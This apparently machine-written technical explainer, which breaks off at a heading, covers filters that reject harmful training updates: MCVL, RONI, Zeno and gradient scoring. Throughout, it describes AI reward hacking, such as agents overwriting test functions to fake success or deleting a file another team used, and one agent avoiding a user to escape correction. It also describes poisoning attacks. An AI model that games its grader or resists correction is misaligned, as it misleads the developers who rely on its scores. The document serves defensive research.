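# Rejecting Harmful Training Updates Before a Model Learns from Them

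## How a training update works and where it can be refused

Machine-learning models learn from data in small steps. At each step, a training program takes a batch of samples, computes how the model would have to change to do better on them, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. Some samples make the model worse, such as a mislabeled image, a document planted by an attacker, or an attempt at a task that scored highly because the model cheated. Because the program reads the samples before it changes the model, developers can first apply a filter, which is a rule that determines whether each sample counts and how strongly.

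Developers have long used filters against wrong labels and sabotaged data. Researchers now also try them against reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in a way that does not serve its developers' goals. But a sample that would teach a model to cheat can look much like one that would teach it a new skill. A filter that removes both prevents the cheating but also keeps the model from learning the skill.

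### Parameters, gradients and steps

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has about four billion of them. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the full list. A sample $z$ is one unit of training data, which can be a labelled example, a single step in a simulated environment, or a complete attempt at a task. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on $z$. For a labelled image, the loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

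The gradient of the loss, $\nabla \ell$, has one entry for each parameter. The entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay put. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. A training step does this for a batch of $B$ samples at once:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

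The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size, and the update is the change from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{new}}$.

Filtering is possible because the batch gradient is the average of the per-sample gradients, so each sample contributes a separate term. If we multiply each term by a weight $w_i$, the ordinary step has every $w_i$ equal to 1. Setting one weight to 0 removes that sample from the update, and setting it to 0.5 halves its contribution, without changing the other samples' gradients.

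In practice, removing a sample changes slightly more than its own term, because common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients and rescale each new one. Training software also usually adds the gradients up without storing them one by one, so a filter that inspects them individually requires extra computation. The formula also covers only a single step. Training computes the next step's gradients at a different $\theta$, so a sample's long-run effect can differ from its immediate one.

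### Reinforcement learning for language models

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the training samples during training, whereas in supervised learning they exist before training starts. The model acts as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, together with the reward it received. For a programming task, the rollout might contain the prompt, everything the model wrote, every command it ran, and a reward of 1 if the code passed its tests or 0 if it failed.

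Training makes some rollouts more probable and others less. What decides the direction and strength of the push is the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, raises the probability of high-advantage responses while removing any incentive to move a probability more than a set fraction in one round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps that limit and takes its idea of "expected" from a group of rollouts on the same prompt. For $k$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, give the advantage of rollout $j$ as

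$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2}+\epsilon}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The numerator compares the rollout's reward with its group's average. The denominator is the group's standard deviation, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. Leaving aside the PPO-style limit and a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point, the gradient is the average of $\hat{A}_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$ over the rollouts. Each term is the direction that makes response $y_j$ more likely, multiplied by a signed strength, $\hat{A}_j$. Training climbs this gradient to increase reward instead of descending it to reduce loss, but as before, the gradient is made of separate terms, here one for each rollout, and a filter can shrink or delete any of them.

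Under this formula, GRPO pushes hardest on a rare success at a problem the model otherwise fails. If only one of the $k$ rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about $\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 3.9 for a group of 16. If half the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of only 1. This matters for filtering because the rare success may be the first honest solution to a hard problem or the first time the model stumbled on a way to cheat. The formula uses only the rewards, so it gives both the same advantage.

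The updated policy generates the next batch, so if an update reinforces a cheat, the cheat will appear more often in that batch. Refusing such updates early takes less work than trying to train the cheat away later, but early on there are few examples from which to recognise it.

### When an update teaches cheating

Developers cannot directly compute or observe what they want from a model, called the intended reward, so training measures and increases a substitute, called the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two differ in several kinds of training. Human ratings reduce many considerations to one number, an AI judge passes on its blind spots, and an automatic check on the final answer does not examine how the model reached it.

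In a programming task, for example, a model has to write a function. A grading program runs the model's file and then calls a test function that compares the results with the correct ones. If the model's file can replace the test function, the model can write a version that always reports success and get a reward of 1 without solving the problem. One of the three training environments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) contains a grading loophole of this kind, and Qwen3-4B exploits it.

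An exact definition has to concern the update, since it is the update that changes the model. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the proxy reward $R$, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ for the same quantity under the intended reward $R^*$. An update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is a reward-hacking update if

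$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

In words, expected proxy reward goes up while expected intended reward goes down. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of its problems and never cheats. After some updates, it overwrites the tests on 30% of problems and honestly solves another 35%. Its proxy score, which is the only number developers see, has risen from 40% to 65%, while its real success rate has fallen from 40% to 35%.

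The definition is strict enough to exclude an update that teaches the model to cheat only on problems it would have failed anyway, because its real success rate would stay at 40% and the second inequality would not hold. Most developers would want to refuse that update too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites work by Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. If the intended reward accounts for those harms, the inequality holds again, but a filter that checks only task success would miss them.

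Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports for 20 models the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash, and puts the four open-weight models between 16.6% and 44.1%.

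Small differences in this ranking mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating somewhat more broadly than fooling a grader. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. Rates also depend heavily on the task. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. All of these tests examine finished models, so they don't directly measure how often cheating occurred and earned reward during training.

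Developers can close loopholes by making tests harder to exploit. Rogero finds general agreement that this reduces reward hacking, but also that developers usually cannot prevent every form of it, and that agents often look for another loophole when one is closed. In 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training before a crash led the company to discover it. A filter can reject updates that would reinforce the use of any remaining loopholes, provided it has some way to recognise them.

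### The four choices behind every filter

Most of the methods come from three older fields. Poisoning defence provides ways to find samples an attacker has planted in the training data, and the practice of assuming that the attacker will adapt. Influence estimation provides methods, such as influence functions, for approximating how much training on one sample changes a chosen measure of the model. Robust statistics provides averages and other estimates that stay close to the true value when some of the data is corrupt.

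Any filter, whatever its origin, requires choosing a unit to evaluate, an effect to predict, a trusted reference for comparison, and a rule for handling flagged samples. These choices are very different in the two methods already mentioned.

Opryshko and colleagues judge a single transition, which is one action together with the reward and new situation that followed. Yang and colleagues judge a whole problem by averaging the gradients of 16 rollouts on it. Judging whole problems takes less compute per rollout and is less noisy, but all the rollouts on a problem are accepted or rejected together. If two of the 16 overwrite the tests, the filter must either keep both cheats or lose 14 honest attempts. Yang and colleagues then train on each accepted problem with 128 rollouts, most of which the filter has never scored. A single transition, on the other hand, may not include enough context to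 identify cheating. Programmers often overwrite files, and one step may not show that the file held the tests.

Predicting an update's effect on proxy reward is useless for catching reward hacking, because a successful hack raises that reward. Opryshko and colleagues train two temporary copies of the model, one with the new transition and one without, and estimate which resulting policy would do better. Yang and colleagues use gradients to predict, without a trial run, whether a small training step on a problem would improve accuracy on a separate validation set. Many filters use a monitor to flag rollouts as reward hacking. The monitor can be a classifier, a probe of the model's internal activity or another language model. Instead of predicting the update's effect, these filters assume that rewarding a hack teaches hacking, which Rogero calls "almost tautologically true".

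Filtering depends on a trusted reference, meaning the data, model or score that developers assume to be sound. Yang and colleagues use a validation set, with at most 200 problems in their standard setting. Opryshko and colleagues use an estimator of future reward, which they first train on transitions without any hacking because it could not otherwise tell hacking from real progress. A reference that shares the loophole is worse than none, because it can make the filter favour harmful samples. If the model could also overwrite the tests on the validation problems, for example, cheating would raise the validation score, and the filter would favour the samples that teach it. A reference can also be too narrow, so that a good but unfamiliar strategy scores badly and the filter falsely rejects a useful sample.

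Finally, the filter has to do something with what it flags. Dropping gives the sample no part in the update, down-weighting gives it a smaller part, and penalising keeps it but lowers its reward so that training pushes against it. In GRPO this choice also affects the other samples, because every advantage depends on the whole group. Take four rollouts on one problem: a hack and an honest solution, each with reward 1, and two honest failures with reward 0. The formula gives these advantages, with the weight already applied where the filter changes it:

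| What the filter does with the hack | Hack | Honest solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Halves its weight | +0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Drops it after computing the advantages | none | +1 | −1 |
| Drops it before computing the advantages | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Penalises it by setting its reward to 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Penalising reinforces the honest solution most strongly and is the only option that makes the hack less likely through the hack's own term in the update. It also does the most harm when the filter is wrong. If the flagged rollout was an unusual but genuine solution, dropping it wastes one good sample, whereas penalising it trains the model away from a correct answer.

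## Testing a sample by training with and without it

The most direct way to find out what a sample would do to a model is to train one copy with it and another without it, then compare the copies against a trusted reference. This takes much more computation than an ordinary update, but it doesn't require a description of what a harmful sample looks like. An early version of the method protected a spam classifier that was small enough to retrain hundreds of times.

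### Rejecting poisoned email

SpamBayes learns from labelled messages to sort email into spam, legitimate mail and unsure. It scores each word by how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most indicative words in a new message. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates a dictionary attack on its training data, in which the attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these messages as spam, and training then raises the spam score of every word in them. An attacker who used 90,000 words common in online newsgroups and controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

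The Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defence tests each message before the spam filter SpamBayes learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from existing mail, trains one classifier on the 20 and a second on the same 20 plus the new message, and counts how many more validation messages the second classifier gets wrong. The defender repeats this five times with fresh draws and averages the results. If the average increase in errors is large enough, the defender leaves the message out of the training set.

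Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the classifier recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers therefore catches every attack in the test without rejecting any ordinary spam. The tiny training set probably helps, because one message in 21 has a much larger effect than one in 10,000. But the harmless messages in the test were all spam, so the experiment does not show how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

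RONI failed against a more focused attack. The attacker wants the victim to miss one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. In one test, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. RONI could not tell these attack messages from ordinary spam because the validation mail contained nothing like the target. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a later variant that measures a sample's effect on the target classification alone, but the defender must know the target to use it. A reward hack that works only on tasks missing from the reference would get through in the same way.

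### Testing whole updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send a central server only the resulting models. The server cannot test individual samples because it never receives them, but it can test each device's contribution. Fang and colleagues adapted RONI for this purpose. For each device, the server builds one combined model with the device's contribution and one without it, then evaluates both on a small validation set. Error-rate rejection compares how many validation examples the two models get wrong. Loss-based rejection compares their loss, which also reflects how confident their predictions are. The server then removes the $c$ contributions that most increase the error rate or loss, where $c$ is its upper limit on the number of compromised devices.

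They tested this with 100 devices, 20 of them compromised, that together learned to recognise handwritten digits. The validation set had 100 images. The server also used one of three rules for combining models that are meant to resist bad contributions. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, median takes the middle value, and Krum adopts the single model closest to its neighbours. These are some of the resulting test error rates:

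| Combining rule | Rule the attack was designed against | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-rate rejection | Loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Loss-based rejection usually does as well as rejection based on error rate, or better, probably because it is more sensitive. With 100 validation images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and one device in 100 often changes the combined model's error rate by less than that.

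Neither version protects Krum, probably because the compromised devices send similar models. If the server leaves one out, Krum can select another that is almost the same, so each looks harmless when tested alone. The same problem could arise in reinforcement learning if many rollouts in a batch used the same hack, because removing any one of them would hardly change the update.

In three cells of the table, the error was higher with rejection than under the attack alone, because the server removed honest contributions. Fang and colleagues also warn that their defences slow a model's adaptation to new data, because the server may mistake the devices that supply the new data for compromised ones.

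Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, avoid the leave-one-out problem by testing each proposed update by itself. If $x$ is the current list of parameters, $u$ a proposed gradient and $\gamma$ the learning rate, its score is

$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x-\gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on a few reference samples. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server took this step alone. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, counts against large steps, which do more damage when they are wrong. The server ranks the gradients by score, discards the lowest $b$ and averages the rest. The honest workers need not be a majority. Xie and colleagues prove that training still converges with a single honest worker, provided that $b$ is at least the number of faulty ones.

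In tests of Zeno, 20 workers trained an image classifier, and 12 of them were faulty. In some runs the faulty workers used wrong labels, and in others they sent gradients pointing the wrong way. Zeno converged in all of these tests, while plain averaging, the median and Krum each failed in at least one. Zeno used four reference images per step, which the server drew after the gradients arrived so that no worker could tailor a gradient to them.

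Zeno checks only the effect of a single update. That works for image classification, where a bad gradient raises the loss immediately. In reinforcement learning, a sample may change the model's behavior only after many updates.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko and colleagues apply the with-and-without test to reward hacking. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), is for learners that estimate a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. (In Zeno, $\gamma$ is the learning rate.) The learner stores its transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws batches from it, so one bad transition can affect thousands of updates. MCVL therefore checks transitions before they enter the buffer. They combine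 MCVL with two standard algorithms, DDQN for tasks with a few discrete actions and TD3 for continuous movements.

The trusted reference is an estimate of how much reward a policy will earn. It has two parts, a reward model $R_\psi$ that predicts the reward for a single action, and the learner's own value function $Q_\theta$. For a path $\tau$ of $n$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat G_n(\tau) = R_\psi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

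The $R_\psi$ terms are the predicted rewards along the path, and the last term estimates everything that comes after it. Both networks first train on a seed dataset that contains no hacking. The algorithm then handles each new transition as follows:

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold $\delta_r$, the transition goes straight into the buffer.
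2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and gives each $l$ ordinary updates. One copy trains on the buffer alone, and the other on the buffer plus the new transition. The software adds the transition to every batch of the second copy, so that its effect does not depend on chance.
3. It runs both resulting policies, $\tilde\pi^0$ (without the transition) and $\tilde\pi^+$ (with it), from the same $k$ starting states for $n$ steps each. The average of $\hat G_n$ over these runs is the policy's score, $\hat J$. The estimator's parameters stay frozen throughout.
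4. The transition enters the buffer only if $\hat J(\tilde\pi^+) \ge \hat J(\tilde\pi^0)$. Otherwise the algorithm discards it and restarts the episode.
5. The real learner takes one training step on the buffer, which also updates the reward model.

The Box Moving test environment shows why this can catch a hack. An agent walks up and down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow pushes a box in that direction. Its task is to push the box up, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. A copy that trains on this reward learns to keep returning to the cell, which pushes the box down. The reward model learned from a version of the corridor without the fault, so it gives this behaviour no bonus, and the copy scores lower than the one that did not train on the faulty reward. If the reward model had trained on the 5 points before scoring, it would have given the hacking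 copy the higher score.

### Judging a change by the current goal

The idea of judging a change by an agent's existing goal comes from theoretical work on agents that can rewrite themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may change any part of its own code, including its goal, but only after proving that the change is beneficial by its current goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a similar kind of agent will not choose to change its utility function, the rule it uses to rate outcomes.

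*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that is supposed to win at chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to the maximum forever. Typing the command is a perfect move by the new utility function but a poor one by the current function, because the agent would stop trying to win. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges that future by its current utility function. MCVL approximates both conditions by using trial updates to predict the later behaviour and a frozen estimator to represent the current goal.

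This principle protects bad goals as well as good ones. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. Visiting the user would correct the mistake. An agent that foresees the correction and judges it by its current reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. MCVL has the same weakness, and Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated initial estimator can entrench bad preferences.

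### What the method guarantees

MCVL's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its estimator. Suppose that $\hat J$ is within $\epsilon$ of the expected intended reward, $J_{R^*}$, for both trial policies. Write the true and estimated effects of the transition as

$$\Delta = J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^+) - J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^0), \qquad \hat\Delta = \hat J(\tilde\pi^+) - \hat J(\tilde\pi^0)$$

Each of the two scores is off by at most $\epsilon$, so $\hat\Delta$ is within $2\epsilon$ of $\Delta$. MCVL admits the transition exactly when $\hat\Delta \ge 0$, and two results follow:

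- **Safety:** if $\Delta < -2\epsilon$, then $\hat\Delta \le \Delta + 2\epsilon < 0$, so MCVL rejects the transition.
- **Permissiveness:** if $\Delta \ge 2\epsilon$, then $\hat\Delta \ge \Delta - 2\epsilon \ge 0$, so MCVL admits it.

For effects between these limits, it may decide either way. The width of that range depends on $\epsilon$. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the reward model's largest error on any single action and $\epsilon_Q$ the value function's largest error. If the scoring runs follow the environment's true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out chance, Opryshko and colleagues show that

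$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n\epsilon_Q$$

With a discount of 0.9, runs of 10 steps, a reward error of 0.1 and a value error of 1, the bound is $6.51\times 0.1 + 0.349\times 1 = 1.0$, since $0.9^{10}\approx 0.349$. MCVL is then certain to reject only transitions that lower the true return by more than 2.0. If the intended reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible return is 10, so a hack could lower the return by up to a fifth of that maximum and still be accepted. MCVL could also wrongly reject a transition that would improve the return by almost 2.0.

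Longer runs would not help in this example, because a reward error of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 over an unlimited future, the same as the value error. They help when the value function is less accurate. With a value error of 3, lengthening the runs from 10 steps to 30 lowers the threshold from 3.4 to 2.2.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states and many of its errors cancel in the comparison. But the bound takes $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ as given. These are worst-case errors over all situations, including those the seed data never covered, and a new hack takes the agent into such situations. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so small losses from many admitted transitions could add up.

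### Seven tests

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds, which are small worlds made of square cells, and in three robot simulations built with the MuJoCo physics engine. Each contains a loophole:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box up | Keep pressing a faulty cell while the box moves down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is there to impose the penalty |
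| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 points |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in a small region that pays a 50-point bonus |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hit the ground hard enough at speed to cause a false sensor reading |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run with the front so low that a sensor overestimates the speed |

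The seed data for the gridworlds came from versions without the loophole. Random movements were enough for the robots because they rarely trigger the hack. The comparison included the ordinary learner, an "oracle" that trained directly on the intended reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after the seed data. Each ran with 10 random seeds per task.

The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while MCVL finished all seven tasks with intended reward comparable to the oracle's. In the robot tasks it also did much better than the frozen policy, so it was still learning while it avoided hacking. In HalfCheetah its average was slightly below the oracle's, though within the margin of error. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that this was because MCVL sometimes rejected legitimate transitions or lost time to restarts.

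The Tomato Watering result is weaker evidence than the other results. MCVL succeeded there only when its scoring runs used a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The agent could not observe this once it used the bucket, so the filter relied on information that developers facing a similar hack might not have.

A variant of Box Moving tests for false rejection by placing the 5-point bonus at the top of the corridor, where collecting it does not interfere with pushing the box up. Opryshko and colleagues report that MCVL admitted these transitions and learned the best policy. An unfamiliar reward therefore does not by itself cause rejection, which depends on whether pursuing the reward takes the agent away from behaviour that the estimator already scores highly.

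That is a good sign of hacking in these tasks, but it can also accompany genuine improvements. If the developers wanted the agent to press the bottom cell, MCVL would receive the same transition and still reject it, because pressing the cell means giving up the upward pushes that the estimator has learned to value. The permissiveness result does not prevent this, since an estimator that has not learned the value of a new activity has a large error. None of the seven tasks includes an improvement of this kind.

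### Filtering compared with staying close to a safe policy

Another way to limit hacking is to keep all the samples but restrict how far training can move the policy. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, presents a method that balances proxy reward against such a constraint. In the form that Opryshko and colleagues examined, training maximises

$$F(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda D(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

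where $\mu_\pi$ describes how often policy $\pi$ visits each situation and takes each action, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ does the same for a safe reference policy, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts.

The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the best honest policy earns 20 at a distance of 5, and a hack earns 100 at a distance of 10. The honest policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is below $(20-10)/5 = 2$. It beats the hack only if $\lambda$ is above $(100-20)/(10-5) = 16$, so no value of $\lambda$ lets it beat both.

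Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable $\lambda$ in each gridworld, using the frozen policy as the safe reference. They tried combinations of two distance measures and two ways of turning the learned values into policies. In Rocks and Diamonds, none of the 10 seeds had a workable $\lambda$ under any combination. Depending on the combination, the share of seeds with one ranged from 0% to 30% in Tomato Watering, 0% to 60% in Box Moving, and 40% to 100% in Absent Supervisor. This is a weakness of the objective, but they only ranked existing policies rather than training new ones with the constraint, and they left out the robot tasks.

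### Which parts of the method matter

Opryshko and colleagues changed one part of MCVL at a time, mostly in Box Moving, to find out which ones it needs.

The test needs to forecast a sample's effect many updates ahead. A version that compared the policy before and after a single gradient step did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changes what the agent does. By the time the behaviour changes, the value function already assigns the hack a high value, and the estimator that is supposed to catch the hack relies on that value function. Longer forecasts that were still too short slowed the learning of the hack but did not stop it.

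An early version trained only one copy of the policy, with the new transition, and compared it with the current policy. Sometimes the copy scored better because it had trained for longer, which hid the harm done by the transition. Training a second copy without the transition, for the same number of updates, fixed this.

MCVL runs its full test only when a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, which worked about as well as testing every transition. Discarding all of these surprising transitions without a test blocked useful learning, and the agent never reached the best policy. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the trial updates can distinguish some new skills from hacks, since a rule based on surprise alone could not.

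Discarding rejected transitions worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. The penalised transitions stayed in the buffer and discouraged the hack in the trial copies too. When a similar transition arrived, the copy that trained on it no longer learned to hack, so comparing the copies could not reveal the danger. In language model training, however, *Steering RL Training* reports that penalising samples reduces reward hacking more than discarding them does.

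Without hack-free seed data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner, but it did not need much. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 training steps on the safe version, and all of them did after 300, although most had not yet learned the best policy for that version.

The comparison that most weakens the case for MCVL removes its filter. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after training it on the seed data, then trained the agent on every transition, using the model's predicted rewards instead of the observed ones. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and all three robot simulations. In those tasks, a reward model that never learned about the hack was enough, and the trial updates added little.

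Only one task, Absent Supervisor, shows a clear benefit from the filter itself. The reward model there contained errors, the unfiltered agent exploited them, and nine of its 10 seeds did worse than the worst oracle seed. The unfiltered agent also hacked in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because the agent lacked the special model of the real tomatoes that MCVL used. In Ant, one seed of the unfiltered agent pushed its predicted reward far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. The filter may help more in complex tasks, where a reward model based on a little seed data would make more mistakes, but these experiments do not test that.

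### Where it could fail

The estimator has to distinguish good from bad behaviour in situations it has not seen. Small changes to the Absent Supervisor environment disrupted this. MCVL detected hacks less consistently when Opryshko and colleagues raised the number of supervisors from one to 10, which changed only how the environment looked. Its rejections also became less reliable when they removed two walls after the seed training.

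Scoring used the environment's true dynamics in six of the seven main tasks, while Tomato Watering needed its special model. A model learned from 50 episodes of random movement also worked in Box Moving. Learning an accurate model is much harder in more complex worlds. Both policies are scored with the same model, so it only has to rank hacking below honest behaviour, but its errors accumulate over long runs.

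A hack can also exploit a reward that the estimator has correctly learned to predict. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for collecting boosts along the track. An agent trained on those points kept collecting boosts instead of finishing the race. Any normal race includes some boosts, so even hack-free data would teach the reward model that they are valuable. The model would then score the repeated collecting highly, and MCVL would accept it for training. Better seed data can't fix this because the reward itself is wrong.

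The same could happen with a language model if an AI judge slightly overrated long answers. Training on honest examples would then bias the estimator toward long answers, and it would accept longer and longer ones. Overwriting a test file is closer to the faulty cell in Box Moving, because a seed dataset could contain no examples of it.

### Cost and use with language models

Each full test requires $2l$ trial updates and $2kn$ steps of simulated behaviour. In Box Moving, that is 1,000 updates and 1,200 steps. In Ant, with $l=10{,}000$, $k=100$ and $n=1{,}000$, judging a single transition takes 20,000 updates and 200,000 steps. This is practical only because of the rule that skips the test when a reward is unsurprising. With that rule, training in the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as without MCVL. HalfCheetah slowed the most, from 65 minutes to 272.

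Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL only on networks with two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units, which are tiny compared with language models. It is unclear whether anyone else has applied it to a language model.

The amount of computation would be a serious obstacle. Suppose each update of a language model uses 256 rollouts and the filter looks 10 updates ahead. Testing every rollout would take 2,570 trial updates for each real one, 10 for each rollout and 10 for a shared comparison copy. Because GRPO has no buffer of old rollouts, each copy would also have to generate new ones as it trained. Testing only rollouts with surprising rewards would help, but any success is surprising on a problem the model usually fails, so the first honest solution and the first hack would both need the full test.

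Developers would also need an estimator that had learned the value of good solutions without learning to reward the hack. The frozen reward model experiment suggests that developers with such an estimator should first try training directly on its scores. Trial updates would be worthwhile only if the estimator was good enough to compare two policies but too easy to exploit as a reward. Estimating a rollout's effect from its gradient avoids the trial updates but still requires a trusted reference.

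## Scoring a sample by its gradient

A sample's gradient shows how training on the sample would change the model's parameters. Developers can compare it with the gradient of the loss on trusted reference data to predict whether the sample would help or harm the model.

### The first-order score

Let $\ell_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the trusted reference. A training step on sample $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. When the move is small, the change in a smooth function is approximately its gradient multiplied by the move, entry by entry, and added up. The reference loss therefore changes by

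$$\ell_{\text{ref}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla\ell_{\text{ref}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

The step lowers the reference loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. The simplest filter keeps the samples with positive dot products. In a batch of $B$ samples, each sample contributes its dot product divided by $B$, so the samples' predicted effects add up to the predicted effect of the whole batch.

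The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, so it is most accurate at low learning rates. Zeno, the federated learning method from the previous section, measures the same fall in loss by trying each step and recomputing the reference loss. The dot product needs only one reference gradient for the whole batch.

The gradient score also covers only one step, which was too short a forecast for MCVL. This matters less for a gradient because it measures a rate of change and can detect very small effects. But a sample whose harm appears only after many updates can still score well.

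### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and the reference gradient is $(2,-1)$. Three samples get these scores:

| Sample gradient | Dot product with $(2,-1)$ | Change in reference loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 2 | −0.2 | Keep |
| $(-1,3)$ | −5 | +0.5 | Reject |
| $(3,2)$ | 4 | −0.4 | Keep |

The filter keeps the third sample, even though part of it does harm, because its first component lowers the reference loss by 0.6 and its second raises the loss by only 0.2. A rollout that taught a useful skill along with a minor cheat could pass for the same reason.

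Suppose the developers mistakenly use the proxy reward as their reference. Their loss falls as proxy reward rises, and its gradient is $(-1,2)$. The first sample's dot product is now −1, so training on it raises this loss by 0.1 and the filter rejects it. The second sample's dot product is 7, so training on it lowers the loss by 0.7 and the filter keeps it. Both decisions are the reverse of the earlier ones. If $(2,-1)$ correctly represents the intended reward, the second sample produces a reward-hacking update, and the proxy-based filter gives it the best score of the three.

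### Adding up the effects over training

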